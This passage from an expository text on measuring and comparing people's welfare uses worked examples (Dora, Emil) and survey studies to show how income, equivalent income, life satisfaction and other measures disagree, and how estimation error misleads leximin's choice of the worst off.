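| Monthly income | €900 | €1,800 |
| Health, out of 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |

Emil would give up €1,000 a month to be in full health. Dora would accept a disability like his in return for an extra €500 a month. All these figures are exact, so if two methods rank Dora and Emil differently, errors in the data can't be the reason.

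### Income, primary goods and capabilities

Dora is worse off than Emil if we rank them by income. She is also worse off on Rawls's index of primary goods if the two have the same rights, liberties and opportunities. Both measures rank people with equal resources as equally well off, but Emil may have to spend much of his extra money on things that Dora can do for free. Sen calls this approach "resource fetishism" because it confuses the means to a good life with the life itself.

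Sen's alternative is to compare people's basic capabilities. Emil is worse off in his ability to move about, but Dora may be worse off in other ways, such as being able to heat her home. A list of capabilities gives no overall level until someone decides how much each item counts. Without weights, we can say only that a person who does worse on every item is worse off overall, which is rare when the list is long.

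A composite index supplies the weights. Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, describe the usual steps, which are to put each item on a common scale, choose the weights and combine the results. If €3,000 a month earns a full score for income, Dora scores 0.3 for income and 1 for health, and Emil scores 0.6 and 0.4. With weight $w$ on income and the rest on health, their totals are:

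$$\text{Dora: } 0.3w + (1-w) \qquad \text{Emil: } 0.6w + 0.4(1-w)$$

With equal weights, Dora gets 0.65 and Emil 0.5, so Emil is worse off. Dora is worse off if income has more than two-thirds of the weight.

A weighted index of well-being applies the same weights to everyone, including people who disagree with them. A person may therefore score lower in a life that they would prefer, which is why Decancq and Neumann call such indices paternalistic. They chose the weights for their own index with a statistical technique for finding the weighted sum that varies most across the population. This gave income a weight of 0.41, employment 0.35 and health 0.24. But how much something varies across a population is a poor guide to how much people value it.

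### Equivalent income

Equivalent income replaces common weights with each person's own view of what matters. It is the income that, together with a fixed reference level of everything else, the person would find exactly as good as their actual life. If person $i$ has income $y_i$ and health $h_i$, and the reference level of health is $\tilde{h}$, their equivalent income $y_i^*$ satisfies

$$(y_i, h_i) \sim_i (y_i^*, \tilde{h}),$$

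where $\sim_i$ means that person $i$ is indifferent between the two.

With full health as the reference, Dora's equivalent income is her actual income, €900. Emil's is €800, because he would give up €1,000 of his €1,800 to be healthy, so he is worse off. If his disability bothered him less, so that he would give up only €600, his equivalent income would be €1,200 and Dora would be worse off.

The choice of reference can also reverse the ranking. If the reference is Emil's state of health, his equivalent income is €1,800. Dora's is €1,400, the income she would need to accept his disability, so she is now worse off. Decancq and Neumann recommend a reference that everyone aspires to, such as perfect health. They argue that because equivalent income ranks people at the reference by income alone, the reference should be a state in which this seems fair. Choosing it is a value judgement, even though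 the preferences come from the people themselves.

*Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2015) proposes equivalent income because levels of life satisfaction can conflict with people's own judgements about their lives. If Dora and Emil have the same preferences and both would rather have Dora's life, her equivalent income is higher than his, but her reported satisfaction may not be.

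Respecting preferences in this way can give odd results when people's preferences differ. Suppose Finn has €1,700 a month and slightly worse health than Emil, but would give up only €300 for full health. His equivalent income is €1,400, so Emil counts as worse off than Finn despite being both richer and healthier. Anyone who thinks that doing better on every item must make a person better off has to reject the measure.

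It also requires information that few surveys collect. Researchers can ask people what they would give up for better health, but many find such questions difficult. They can also study people's choices, but people don't choose whether to be ill. Decancq and Neumann instead estimated how much income, health and employment contributed to reported life satisfaction in Germany, and used those estimates to calculate the trade-offs. They allowed the value of income to vary with sex, age group and whether someone lived with a partner, so people who matched on all three had the same estimated preferences.

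Some of the results are hard to take literally. The group with the lowest equivalent incomes would supposedly pay an average of €5,764 a month for perfect health, about five times their average income.

Equivalent income also depends on which parts of life the researcher includes. *Does going beyond income make a difference?*, which uses a European survey, adds housing quality, crime and environmental quality to income, health and unemployment. A person whose main hardship is a dangerous neighbourhood could be among the worst off when the researcher uses that list but not when the researcher uses the German one.

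### Extended preferences

Another method is to ask an observer to imagine being each person in turn and say whether they would rather be Dora, with her life and tastes, or Emil, with his. The answer is called an extended preference because it ranks combinations of a person and a situation. Murakami and Nagahisa (2021), in *On the resource allocation problems with interpersonal comparisons of welfare*, write $(x, i) \succsim_E (y, j)$ to mean that being person $i$ with goods $x$ is at least as good as being person $j$ with goods $y$. The observer must respect each person's own ranking of situations, so if Dora prefers tea to coffee, the observer must rank being Dora with tea above being Dora with coffee.

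This requirement does not settle how Dora compares with Emil. Suppose they are dividing 12 kilos of rice and each always wants more. One observer thinks equal amounts make them equally well off, so leximin gives them 6 kilos each. Another thinks Emil needs twice as much rice as Dora to be equally well off, so leximin gives her 4 kilos and him 8. Both observers respect everyone's preferences. Murakami and Nagahisa prove more generally that when people share divisible goods, there is no division that leximin selects under every extended preference.

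They also consider reasoning in the opposite direction, from a distribution that people accept to the comparisons that would support it. For example, leximin selects the outcome of a market in which everyone starts with an equal income only if the observer judges people's welfare by the market value of what they have. Reasoning this way might reveal which comparisons a society already relies on. But we cannot then use those comparisons to justify the distribution, because we derived them from it.

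Hausman objects that there is no suitable observer. Whether Emil is worse off than Dora should not depend on what a bystander prefers, and a bystander might want to be Emil because he is brave. If the bystander prefers Dora's life because she seems better off, the preference depends on a comparison we have not yet explained. Psychologists could explain how people with Emil's history come to want what they want, but Hausman sees no evidence that could show how well satisfied those wants are compared with Dora's.

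Decancq and Neumann use a version by the legal scholar Matthew Adler that replaces the observer's intuitions with a formula. It builds on Harsanyi's work and assumes that two reference lives are equally good for everyone. If $V_i$ is the utility function that represents person $i$'s choices between lotteries, the person's welfare in life $\ell$ is

$$\frac{V_i(\ell) - V_i(\ell^+)}{V_i(\ell^{++}) - V_i(\ell^+)},$$

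where $\ell^+$ is the worse reference life and $\ell^{++}$ the better one.

Suppose the reference lives are destitution and comfort. Dora is indifferent between her present life and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of comfort and a 40 per cent chance of destitution, so her level is 0.6. Emil is indifferent at a 50 per cent chance of comfort, so his level is 0.5 and he is worse off. If he were more cautious and needed at least a 65 per cent chance of comfort to accept the gamble, his level would be 0.65 and Dora would be worse off. This measure can therefore give a person priority for help because they are more willing to gamble, and it is disputed whether attitudes to risk should affect comparisons of welfare at all.

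### Scaling by each person's best and worst

The zero-one rule uses the same formula, but the reference lives are the best and worst that each person can conceive of. Dora has never imagined anything better than comfort or worse than destitution, so her level is still 0.6. Emil also regards comfort as the best life, but since his accident he can imagine something much worse than destitution. Suppose that on a scale where destitution is 0 and comfort is 1, he places this worst life at −1. His present life, at 0.5 on that scale, is three-quarters of the way from his worst life to his best, so his level is now 0.75 and Dora is worse off.

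Emil now ranks as better off than her only because he can imagine more misery. Likewise, people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off. Hausman accepts this consequence and treats it as an objection to defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. The rule also requires a consistent scale with a top and a bottom, and he doubts that many people's preferences come close to having one.

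It would be easier to use the best and worst of the options actually available, but Hausman warns that this is a different rule. It can also lead an agent that is meant to give priority to the worst off to take a majority vote instead. In a choice between two options, everyone gets 1 in the option they prefer and 0 in the other. If nobody is indifferent, leximin picks the option with fewer zeros, which is the one that most people prefer.

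### Asking people how satisfied they are

The simplest method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. If Emil answers 5 and Dora answers 8, this method ranks Emil as worse off. Decancq and Neumann divide answering into two steps. Emil first judges his life against other lives, then turns that judgement into a number. Even if he and Dora have the same preferences and agree about whose life is better, they may use the numbers so differently that the person with the worse life gives the higher answer.

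Sen's example is a battered housewife who has adapted to her situation and says she is happy. As with Sen's cheerful disabled man, whether her answer is wrong depends on whether welfare is how a person feels or what they are able to do. Kenneth Arrow described the opposite case, a person who has cultivated a taste for rare claret and plovers' eggs and is dissatisfied with a life most people would envy.

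In the German data, life satisfaction is lowest around age 47. Decancq and Neumann suggest that people then lower their expectations, so they later report more satisfaction with the same or even worse circumstances. Higher education may have the opposite effect by raising expectations. But it may also improve people's lives directly, and Decancq and Neumann could not separate the two effects. Personality raises a similar difficulty. If we adjust for Emil's negative attitude to himself, we may be correcting for how he uses the scale or removing part of his unhappiness.

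Survey researchers try to correct for differences in how people use rating scales with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent rates on the same scale. Suppose Dora and Emil each rate their own lives and those of Gus, who has a steady job and a bad back, and Hana, who has lost her job and lives alone. Dora gives Gus 9, Hana 7 and herself 8, which puts her between the two. Emil gives Gus 4, Hana 2 and himself 5, which puts him above both. Relative to the vignettes, Dora is worse off than Emil, although she rated herself 3 points higher than he rated himself.

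This correction assumes that Dora pictures Gus and Hana as being as well off as Emil pictures them, and that Dora and Emil judge themselves by the standards they apply to other people. The first assumption would fail if Emil took a bad back more seriously than Dora does. The vignettes also don't correct for adaptation. If Dora has come to feel content with very little, but judges other people's lives as she always did, her answer will still place her above people whose circumstances are no worse than hers.

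Comparing averages adds another problem, because an average, like a sum, depends on the distances between answers. If two people in one village both answer 5, and two in another answer 2 and 7, the first village has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. But if an answer of 7 really represents a welfare level of 12, the second village has the higher average, 7 to 5. Using average satisfaction to decide which village to help could therefore direct aid to the wrong one.

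### How far the measures agree

The methods divide evenly over Dora and Emil.

| Method | Dora | Emil | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €900 | €1,800 | Dora |
| Index with equal weights | 0.65 | 0.5 | Emil |
| Equivalent income, with full health as the reference | €900 | €800 | Emil |
| Lotteries between two shared reference lives | 0.6 | 0.5 | Emil |
| Zero-one rule | 0.6 | 0.75 | Dora |
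| Life satisfaction as reported | 8 | 5 | Emil |
| Life satisfaction compared with vignettes | Between Hana and Gus | Above both | Dora |
| Equivalent income, with Emil's health as the reference | €1,400 | €1,800 | Dora |

Real populations show similar disagreement. Decancq and Neumann compared five measures using a 2010 survey of 14,027 people in Germany aged 25 or over. For each measure, they looked at the bottom 9.2 per cent, which was the share who rated their life satisfaction at 4 or below. The table shows the averages for each group. The lottery-based measure is their version of Adler's formula.

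| Group | Monthly income, adjusted for household size | Health, out of 100 | Unemployed | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | €1,705 | 76 | 6% | 7.0 |
| Lowest income | €619 | 71 | 33% | 5.8 |
| Lowest composite index | €980 | 59 | 70% | 5.4 |
| Lowest life satisfaction | €1,317 | 58 | 17% | 3.0 |
| Lowest equivalent income | €1,125 | 37 | 24% | 5.2 |
| Lowest on the lottery-based measure | €1,166 | 37 | 22% | 5.4 |

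A government that used income to identify the worst off would mostly help people with little money whose health was close to average. Using equivalent income, more than half of the people it helped would be pensioners, and 59 per cent would have a disability, compared with 16 per cent of the whole sample. Using the composite index, most would be unemployed.

Only 0.87 per cent of the sample were in the bottom group on all five measures, while more than 24 per cent were in it on at least one. Income and life satisfaction had especially little overlap. About 2 per cent of the sample were in the bottom group on both, so about two in nine of the people with the lowest incomes were also among the least satisfied. If the two measures were unrelated, about 0.85 per cent of the sample would be in the bottom group on both.

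Equivalent income and the lottery-based measure agreed most, sharing about 80 per cent of their bottom groups. But the researchers calculated both from the same estimated preferences, so this agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The survey also had no questions about lotteries between lives, so they had to infer people's attitudes to them from a general question about willingness to take risks.

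Other countries show the same pattern. Decancq and Neumann cite a comparison of four approaches to poverty in Peru and India that found little overlap between the people classified as poor under each approach. In Russian data from 1995 to 2003, Decancq and colleagues also found that different groups were worst off on different measures.

Some of this disagreement must come from errors. A person's answer about life satisfaction may depend on their mood that day, and a crude health index will miss some illnesses. Better data would probably increase the overlap, but the methods disagreed about Dora and Emil even though their figures were exact. An agent could learn from a more careful interview exactly how much Emil would give up to walk again, but not whether that amount, his satisfaction or his income should determine how well off he is.

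An agent that takes several measures seriously could limit itself to comparisons that hold on every measure, much as Pivato's rules do with different scales. It would leave Dora and Emil unranked. In a sample the size of the German one, it could still pick out the 120 or so people in the bottom group on every measure, who would have a strong claim to help. But leximin gives priority to the worst-off person among them, and that may be a different person on different measures.

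## Why the person with the lowest estimate is often not the worst off

Even if a society has agreed on how to measure and compare people's welfare, an agent has only estimates of their welfare levels. Leximin applied to these estimates gives priority to the person with the lowest one. That person is usually badly off. But low welfare and downward error both reduce an estimate, so the lowest estimate in a large population tends to belong to someone whose welfare is both low and underestimated.

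### The lowest of many estimates

The effect is easiest to see when everyone is equally well off. Suppose 1,000 people all have a welfare level of 50, and an agent estimates each person's welfare from one interview. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the estimates lie between 40 and 60. But the lowest estimate will be about 18.

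| Number of people | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate, for noise with standard deviation $s$ | Lowest estimate if everyone is at 50 and $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.5s$ | 35 |
| 100 | $2.5s$ | 25 |
| 1,000 | $3.2s$ | 18 |

The shortfall is entirely error, since everyone here is equally well off. It is an example of the winner's curse: an item picked for its extreme estimate tends to have a less extreme true value. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) discusses the curse in cases such as picking the most effective policy in a randomised trial, where the usual estimate of the winner's effect is biased. Under leximin, the "winner" is the person with the lowest estimate, and their true level is usually higher than that estimate.

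The shortfall grows with the number of people because each extra interview is another chance for a large error. An agent that screens 1,000 people to find one recipient therefore acts on a less accurate estimate, on average, than one that screens 10, even if every interview is equally reliable.

Any error that differs between people, including a person-specific bias, produces the curse. If some people habitually understate their welfare, the lowest estimate is likely to be one of theirs.

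### How much of a low estimate to believe

Some people really are worse off than others, and a low estimate is evidence that someone is one of them. This evidence is stronger when people's true welfare varies more relative to the noise in the estimates.

Suppose that true levels follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and that the noise is independent of them and also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Given an estimate $\hat{w}_i$, the expected true level of person $i$ is

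$$m + r(\hat{w}_i - m), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

This is the posterior mean, the average true welfare level of everyone who would get that estimate. Here $r$ is the estimate's reliability, the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences in welfare. With no noise, $r$ is 1 and the posterior mean equals the estimate, but as noise increases, $r$ falls toward 0 and our best guess for each person moves toward the population average.

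For example, take 1,000 people whose true levels have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and noise that also has a standard deviation of 10. The variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 + 100}$, or about 14.1. The lowest estimate will be about $50 - 3.24 \times 14.1$, or 4. Reliability is 0.5, so that person's expected true level is halfway between 4 and 50, or about 27. The lowest true level in the population is about 18, and it usually belongs to someone else.

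The halfway point is a reasonable estimate even though the agent measured this person at 4, because a measurement of 4 can arise in several ways. The person's true level could be 4, which is 4.6 standard deviations below average, with no measurement error. Or their true level could be 27 and the error −23, each of which is 2.3 standard deviations below its average. Under the normal distribution, two moderately unusual events are much more likely to occur together than one very unusual event is to occur alone. Here the second combination is about 200 times as likely as the first.

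The person with the lowest estimate has about a one in eight chance of being the worst off. In a population like this one, about 11 people have true levels below 27, and leximin gives each of them priority over the person the agent picks.

The same choice would almost certainly satisfy a less demanding rule, such as one that only requires a programme to find members of the bottom fifth by true level, like the programme Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues model. A person with an estimate of 4 has about a 98 per cent chance of being in that group, even though the same data may be far too noisy to find the worst-off person.

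The formula for the posterior mean already corrects for the winner's curse. If we know $m$, $r$ and a person's estimate, the fact that the other 999 estimates were higher gives us no further information about that person. An agent that takes the estimate at face value will misjudge both how badly off the person is and how much it has helped them. If it gives the person a grant that raises their level by 5 and then interviews them again, it should expect an estimate of about 32. The person will seem to have gained 28 points, but 23 of those come from the error in the first interview.

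### When some estimates are noisier than others

If every estimate is equally reliable, the posterior means are in the same order as the estimates. The person with the lowest estimate is then still the agent's best guess at who is worst off, although that guess is probably wrong. When some people's estimates are noisier than others', the best guess may be someone else.

Suppose the same 1,000 people have true levels around 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the quality of someone's records is unrelated to how well off they are. The agent has good records for 900 of them, with noise of 5, and patchy records for the other 100, with noise of 20.

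| | 900 people with good records | 100 people with patchy records |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lowest estimate, on average | 14 | −6 |
| Expected true level of the person with that estimate | 21 | 39 |

About 99 times in 100, the lowest estimate belongs to someone with patchy records. That person's expected level is 39, and about 130 of the 1,000 people are below that level. The chance that this person is in the bottom fifth is about 62 per cent. Among the other 900 people, the one with the lowest estimate has an expected level of 21, but leximin applied to the estimates gives priority to the person with patchy records, who is probably much better off.

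An agent that only ranks the estimates will miss this, because −6 is lower than 14. Someone with patchy records would need an estimate of about −94 to have an expected level of 21. An agent needs at least an estimate for each person and a measure of how reliable it is.

It also needs the right average. People with patchy official records may be poorer than everyone else. If the true levels of the 100 averaged 30 instead of 50, their lowest estimate would be about −26, and the person with that estimate would have an expected level of about 19, making them a better candidate for the worst off than anyone with good records. The agent must know this group's average to tell the two situations apart, but patchy records make it harder to find out.

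The same problem arises with groups, because an average over a few people is noisier than an average over many. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that the usual measures of how unequally a predictive model performs across groups overstate the inequality, even when the model serves every group equally well. One such measure is the gap between the best-served and worst-served group.

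In one simulation by Lum and colleagues, a model has a true success rate of 80 per cent for each of 100 groups of 50 members. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will be about 65 per cent and the highest about 93 per cent. An agent that wanted to help the worst-served group would find a group that seems badly served, even though the model serves every group equally well. In another simulation, they divided 5,000 people evenly among more and more groups, from 5 up to 150. As the number of groups rose, the measurements overstated the differences between groups by more, both because there were more groups to choose from and because each group was smaller.

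Adding a margin of error to the statistic does not necessarily help. A common way to estimate one is the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. Lum and colleagues used it to find 95 per cent intervals for the variance between groups that were equal, and the intervals missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 simulated datasets. Resampling adds a second layer of noise, which also looks like inequality. After they corrected for both layers, 99.7 per cent of the intervals included zero.

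They then tested a model that predicts which Americans earn over $50,000 a year, using census records from 1994. People over 85, the oldest group, made up 0.1 per cent of the test data. Without the correction, the model seemed clearly better at identifying high earners of some ages and races than others, but the corrected results were consistent with no difference. Analysts sometimes leave out small groups, but Lum and colleagues point out that this may further marginalise people who are already marginalised. An agent following leximin that left out small groups would exclude some of the people who might be worst off.

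### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed noise produces an error of five standard deviations or more, in either direction, less than once in a million measurements. But a clerk who drops two digits from an income, or a program that records a missing answer as zero, can produce an error of almost any size, and such mistakes are not that rare.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value beyond $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows. For errors that lower an estimate, the condition is

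$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(\text{error} < -x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

If the noise is normal, a very low estimate most likely comes from a combination of low well-being and a negative error, but if the noise is heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from one large error in the estimate for someone with ordinary well-being. For example, when an estimate is 100 points below average, a true shortfall of 50 points may be so improbable that an error of 100 points explains the estimate better than a true shortfall of 50 combined with an error of 50.

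The next table compares the two kinds of noise. In both columns, true levels are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The heavy-tailed noise follows Student's $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model for data with occasional extreme values.

| Estimate | Expected true level with normal noise | Expected true level with heavy-tailed noise |
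|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 30 | 37 |
| 0 | 25 | 40 |
| −50 | 0 | 46 |

The two columns agree at an estimate of 20 but move in opposite directions below it. With heavy-tailed noise, a lower estimate in this range is a sign that the person is better off, because the estimate is more likely to be a mistake. Someone with an estimate of −50 is probably close to average, so the agent should be more concerned about someone with an estimate of 20. Among 1,000 people, the lowest estimate will usually be below zero.

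This example illustrates a general result. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study scores that equal a true value plus an error. They ask how the average true value among cases with scores beyond a threshold changes as the threshold becomes more extreme. They are mainly interested in training language models and state their theorems for very high scores, but reversing the signs gives the results for very low ones.

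If the error is heavy-tailed, the average true value of the selected cases returns to the average of the whole population. In terms of welfare, people with sufficiently low estimates are on average no worse off than anyone else. The theorem has these conditions:

- The error is independent of the true level.
- True levels have a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is extreme, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
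- Extreme true levels are much rarer than extreme errors. More exactly, the chance of a true level beyond $t$, multiplied by $t^p$ for some $p$ greater than 1, must become negligible compared with the chance of an error beyond $t$.

A companion theorem covers errors whose tails shrink very fast, such as normally distributed errors. If the error is independent of the true level, and true levels can be arbitrarily low, then as the threshold falls, the expected true level of the people whose estimates fall below it keeps falling too, although the winner's curse still makes their estimates too low.

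Both theorems describe a limit, so an agent cannot use them to work out when a particular low estimate stops being informative. They also assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues think often fails in practice. In their example, only cases close to the average have errors, which are normally distributed. In a welfare version, people with true levels between 40 and 60 have irregular earnings, so their estimates have noise of 20, while everyone else's estimates are exact. Among 1,000 people, the lowest estimate will almost certainly belong to someone between 40 and 60, because noise will put a few of that group's estimates far below the lowest true level in the population. The lowest estimates fail to identify the worst off even though the errors average zero at every true level and have no heavy tails.

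A government may know roughly how much poverty it has and still be unable to tell who is poorest, because errors are easier to correct for in statistics that describe a whole population. *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error* (Chesher and Schluter, 2002) derives approximations for how errors distort various measures of poverty and inequality. The distortions depend on the variance of the errors and on features of the observed incomes, but not on the shape of the error distribution. Someone who knows the variance can therefore calculate a corrected poverty measure, as the paper illustrates with data on household spending in Indonesia. But the two kinds of noise in the table lead to very different conclusions about the person with the lowest estimate, even though they have the same variance.

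### Implausibly low values in household surveys

Household surveys contain many values that are too low to be anyone's usual standard of living. The World Bank's *Bottom coding for global poverty and inequality measurement* mentions households in rich countries that report an income of less than 1 cent a day. A person with no income can live on savings between jobs, but nobody can go on consuming almost nothing. A diet of basic staples with just enough energy for survival costs at least 24 cents a day at 2017 prices, adjusted for differences in purchasing power between countries.

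Since 2024, the Bank has replaced every recorded value between 0 and 25 cents with 25 cents before calculating its statistics. The threshold comes from *Bottom-Coding for the Measurement of Global Poverty and Inequality* (Yonzan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of setting it using more than 800 consumption surveys. Values in this range make up less than 1 per cent of observations in about 95 per cent of the nearly 2,000 surveys the Bank uses from the past 25 years.

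Incomes below the 25-cent floor matter more when a statistic gives more weight to the bottom of the distribution. Raising them to the floor has no effect on the share of people below the international poverty line of $2.15 a day. It changes the squared poverty gap, which gives extra weight to the poorest, by at most 2 per cent in any survey from that period. But it greatly changes the World Bank's ranking of countries by its Prosperity Gap, which measures how far people are from a global standard of prosperity and gives much more weight to those furthest away. In a comparison of 46 countries, the raw data put Norway 41st, Austria 42nd and Sweden 44th, all below Peru, where average income is about six times lower. With the floor, Norway is 6th, Austria 14th, Sweden 16th and Peru 42nd.

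Leximin is even more sensitive to these values than the Prosperity Gap, which averages over everyone. It would rank countries by their lowest recorded income alone, unless there were ties. The 25-cent floor would prevent the most extreme errors, but it would also create ties among everyone below it, so a destitute household would look the same as one with a typing error in its record.

Another problem with income data is that many surveys include negative incomes. LIS (2025), a data centre that makes income surveys from different countries comparable, examined 909 surveys and found zero or negative disposable incomes in 810 and negative ones in 605. An agent that applied leximin to the raw figures in any of those 605 surveys would give first priority to a household with a negative income. The World Bank excludes negative incomes from its analysis because there is evidence that people with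 negative incomes may not be poor. Some may be business owners who made a loss during the period the survey covered.

Meyer, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Income Data and Extreme Poverty*, linked two large US household surveys to administrative data on taxes and benefits. More than 90 per cent of the households that seemed to be living on less than $2 per person a day turned out not to be in extreme poverty once the researchers counted benefits in kind, replaced survey answers with administrative records of earnings and benefits, and allowed for substantial assets.

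Not all of that is noise, since counting assets or benefits in kind changes what the researchers are measuring. But in an earlier version of the study, Meyer and colleagues attribute nearly 80 per cent of the misclassifications to errors or omissions in reported cash income. They also found that households kept out of extreme poverty only by benefits in kind were among the most materially deprived in the country. So someone wrongly recorded as extremely poor may be badly off by other standards or quite comfortable, and their reported income does not show which.

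Large errors can arise even when everyone answers truthfully. The World Bank's *Insights and illusions of consumption measurement* describes two families who each spend $200 on eating out every four weeks. One buys a $50 pizza dinner each week, and the other has a single $200 dinner. A survey that covers one week will usually record no restaurant spending for the second family, although the two are equally well off.

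Researchers used a survey of 25,000 households in Iraq to estimate how far a one-week diary can differ from a household's usual consumption. Every household kept a diary of what it acquired over one week, and about a third, chosen at random, also recalled what food they had consumed in the week before. The researchers compared the two records to estimate the distribution of usual consumption. They found about a 15 per cent chance that a diary would show less than half of a household's usual consumption, and about a 4 per cent chance that it would show at least double. If 1,000 equally well-off households kept such diaries, about 150 would appear to consume less than half of what they usually do.

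The diaries and the recalled figures also rank households differently. At the bottom of the distribution, the recalled figures were closer to estimated usual consumption, so recall, the cheaper method, measured poverty better. But the researchers found no evidence that recall errors average out to zero, so asking the same households to recall more weeks might not remove them.

Repeated surveys show how quickly people can seem to leave the bottom. *Persistent transitions and chronic poverty in Nigeria* (Burger, Prinsloo and Jolliffe, 2025) follows 4,217 Nigerian households through survey rounds in 2011, 2013 and 2015. In each round, about 31 per cent of people were below $2.15 a day, but they were often different people. Of those who were poor in 2011, 39 per cent were above the line in 2013. The share was still 39 per cent in 2015, though it should have been much higher if those people had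 escaped for good and others had continued to follow them.

We would expect that pattern if many of the moves were errors that disappeared in the next round. Burger and colleagues used statistical models that allow for such errors, and they estimate that ignoring the errors makes about 40 per cent of chronic poverty look temporary. This figure is less certain than the raw counts because the models rely on assumptions about how poverty really changes between rounds. But the researchers also found that households with inconsistent answers elsewhere in the survey moved in and out of poverty more often, which supports the explanation that many of the moves were errors.

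### How uncertain a rank is

Researchers can estimate how wrong a ranking might be. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends work on the winner's curse to every position in a ranking, including the last. The paper uses estimates of how growing up in each of the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States affects the adult incomes of children from poorer families. A commuting zone is a group of counties that share a labour market.

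One set of estimates compares children who moved between areas to isolate the effect of place, but its samples are fairly small. New Orleans has the lowest estimate, −0.391 with a standard error of 0.111, meaning that each year of childhood there lowers a person's adult income rank by about 0.4 percentile points. Correcting for its selection as the lowest raises the estimate to 0.009, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.532 to 0.050, so growing up there may do almost no harm.

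Fresno, second from last at −0.377, moves in the other direction, to −0.732. New Orleans finished only 0.014 below Fresno. If New Orleans's true effect were much worse than Fresno's estimate, we would expect it to have come last by a wider margin, so the correction raises its estimate. By similar reasoning, Fresno only just avoided last place, so the correction lowers its estimate. This does not show that Fresno is worse than New Orleans. The two cities' intervals overlap, and Andrews and colleagues say they aim to correct the estimates within a given ranking, not to produce a better one.

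A second set of estimates gives the average adult income rank of children who grew up in each area. It uses much larger samples, so the noise is tiny compared with the differences between areas, and the corrections hardly change the estimates. Charlotte is last, with an estimate of 0.355 both before and after the correction. These estimates largely avoid the winner's curse, but they don't isolate the effect of the area itself, because families in different areas may differ in other ways that affect their children's incomes.

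Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, measure the uncertainty of ranks. For each place, they find a set of ranks that contains its true rank with a probability of at least 95 per cent. They calculate an interval for the difference between that place and each of the others, making the intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true differences at once. If an interval lies entirely above or entirely below zero, one of the two places is clearly better. Counting the places that are clearly better and clearly worse than the given place gives the highest and lowest ranks in its set.

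They illustrate the method with five commuting zones, ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults.

| Zone | Estimate | Standard error | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 or 5 |

Albany has the lowest and most precise estimate of the five, but Jordan's estimate is so imprecise that Jordan might be worse off. How certain we can be about a person's rank depends on the quality of other people's data as well as their own. An agent that wants to know whether Albany is last should therefore collect more data on Jordan.

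How informative a ranking is depends heavily on the number and size of the places in it. Mogstad and colleagues found that each of the 50 largest commuting zones had a narrow range of possible ranks when they used the large samples. So did the developed countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, where only a few countries could be among the bottom three. But the rankings became much less informative when they included all commuting zones, looked at counties or neighbourhoods, or used only the children who had moved.

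Governments often need those finer rankings. In an experiment in and around Seattle, researchers offered to help low-income families move to neighbourhoods where, according to the estimates, poor children do well as adults. A neighbourhood qualified if its estimate was in the top third for the county. Mogstad and colleagues show that a neighbourhood might be in that third only because of statistical uncertainty. An agent following leximin would have to use the same data to find the single worst neighbourhood in the county.

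## How estimation error changes which option leximin picks

An agent often has to choose between options, such as two health plans, without needing to say who is worst off. Each option has its own worst-off person, so the agent forecasts everyone's welfare under each option and compares the lowest forecasts. It may misidentify the worst-off person and still choose the right option, if that option is better for both the person it named and the person it missed. But it may also choose the wrong option, because the lowest of many estimates is a poor estimate of the lowest true level.

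### A difference of 0.01

In *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022) study how to choose a committee or consumer panel that represents every group in a population. They rank panels by leximin, which they call "leximax", and measure each group's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their examples has two groups and two options.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
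|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0 | 1 |
| Panel B | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Leximin picks panel B, because its lowest level is 0.01 and panel A's is 0. But if either figure for panel B is too high by 0.01, one hundredth of the scale, the true lowest levels are equal. Leximin would then compare the second-lowest levels and pick panel A, where group 2 gets everything instead of almost nothing.

The worst-off group can lose little here. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if no estimate is wrong by more than $\delta$, the estimated level at each rank is also wrong by at most $\delta$, even if the errors change the order of the groups. At worst, the agent rates the lowest level of its chosen option $\delta$ too high and the lowest level of the best option $\delta$ too low. The worst-off position therefore loses at most $2\delta$, but there is no such limit on what everyone else can lose.

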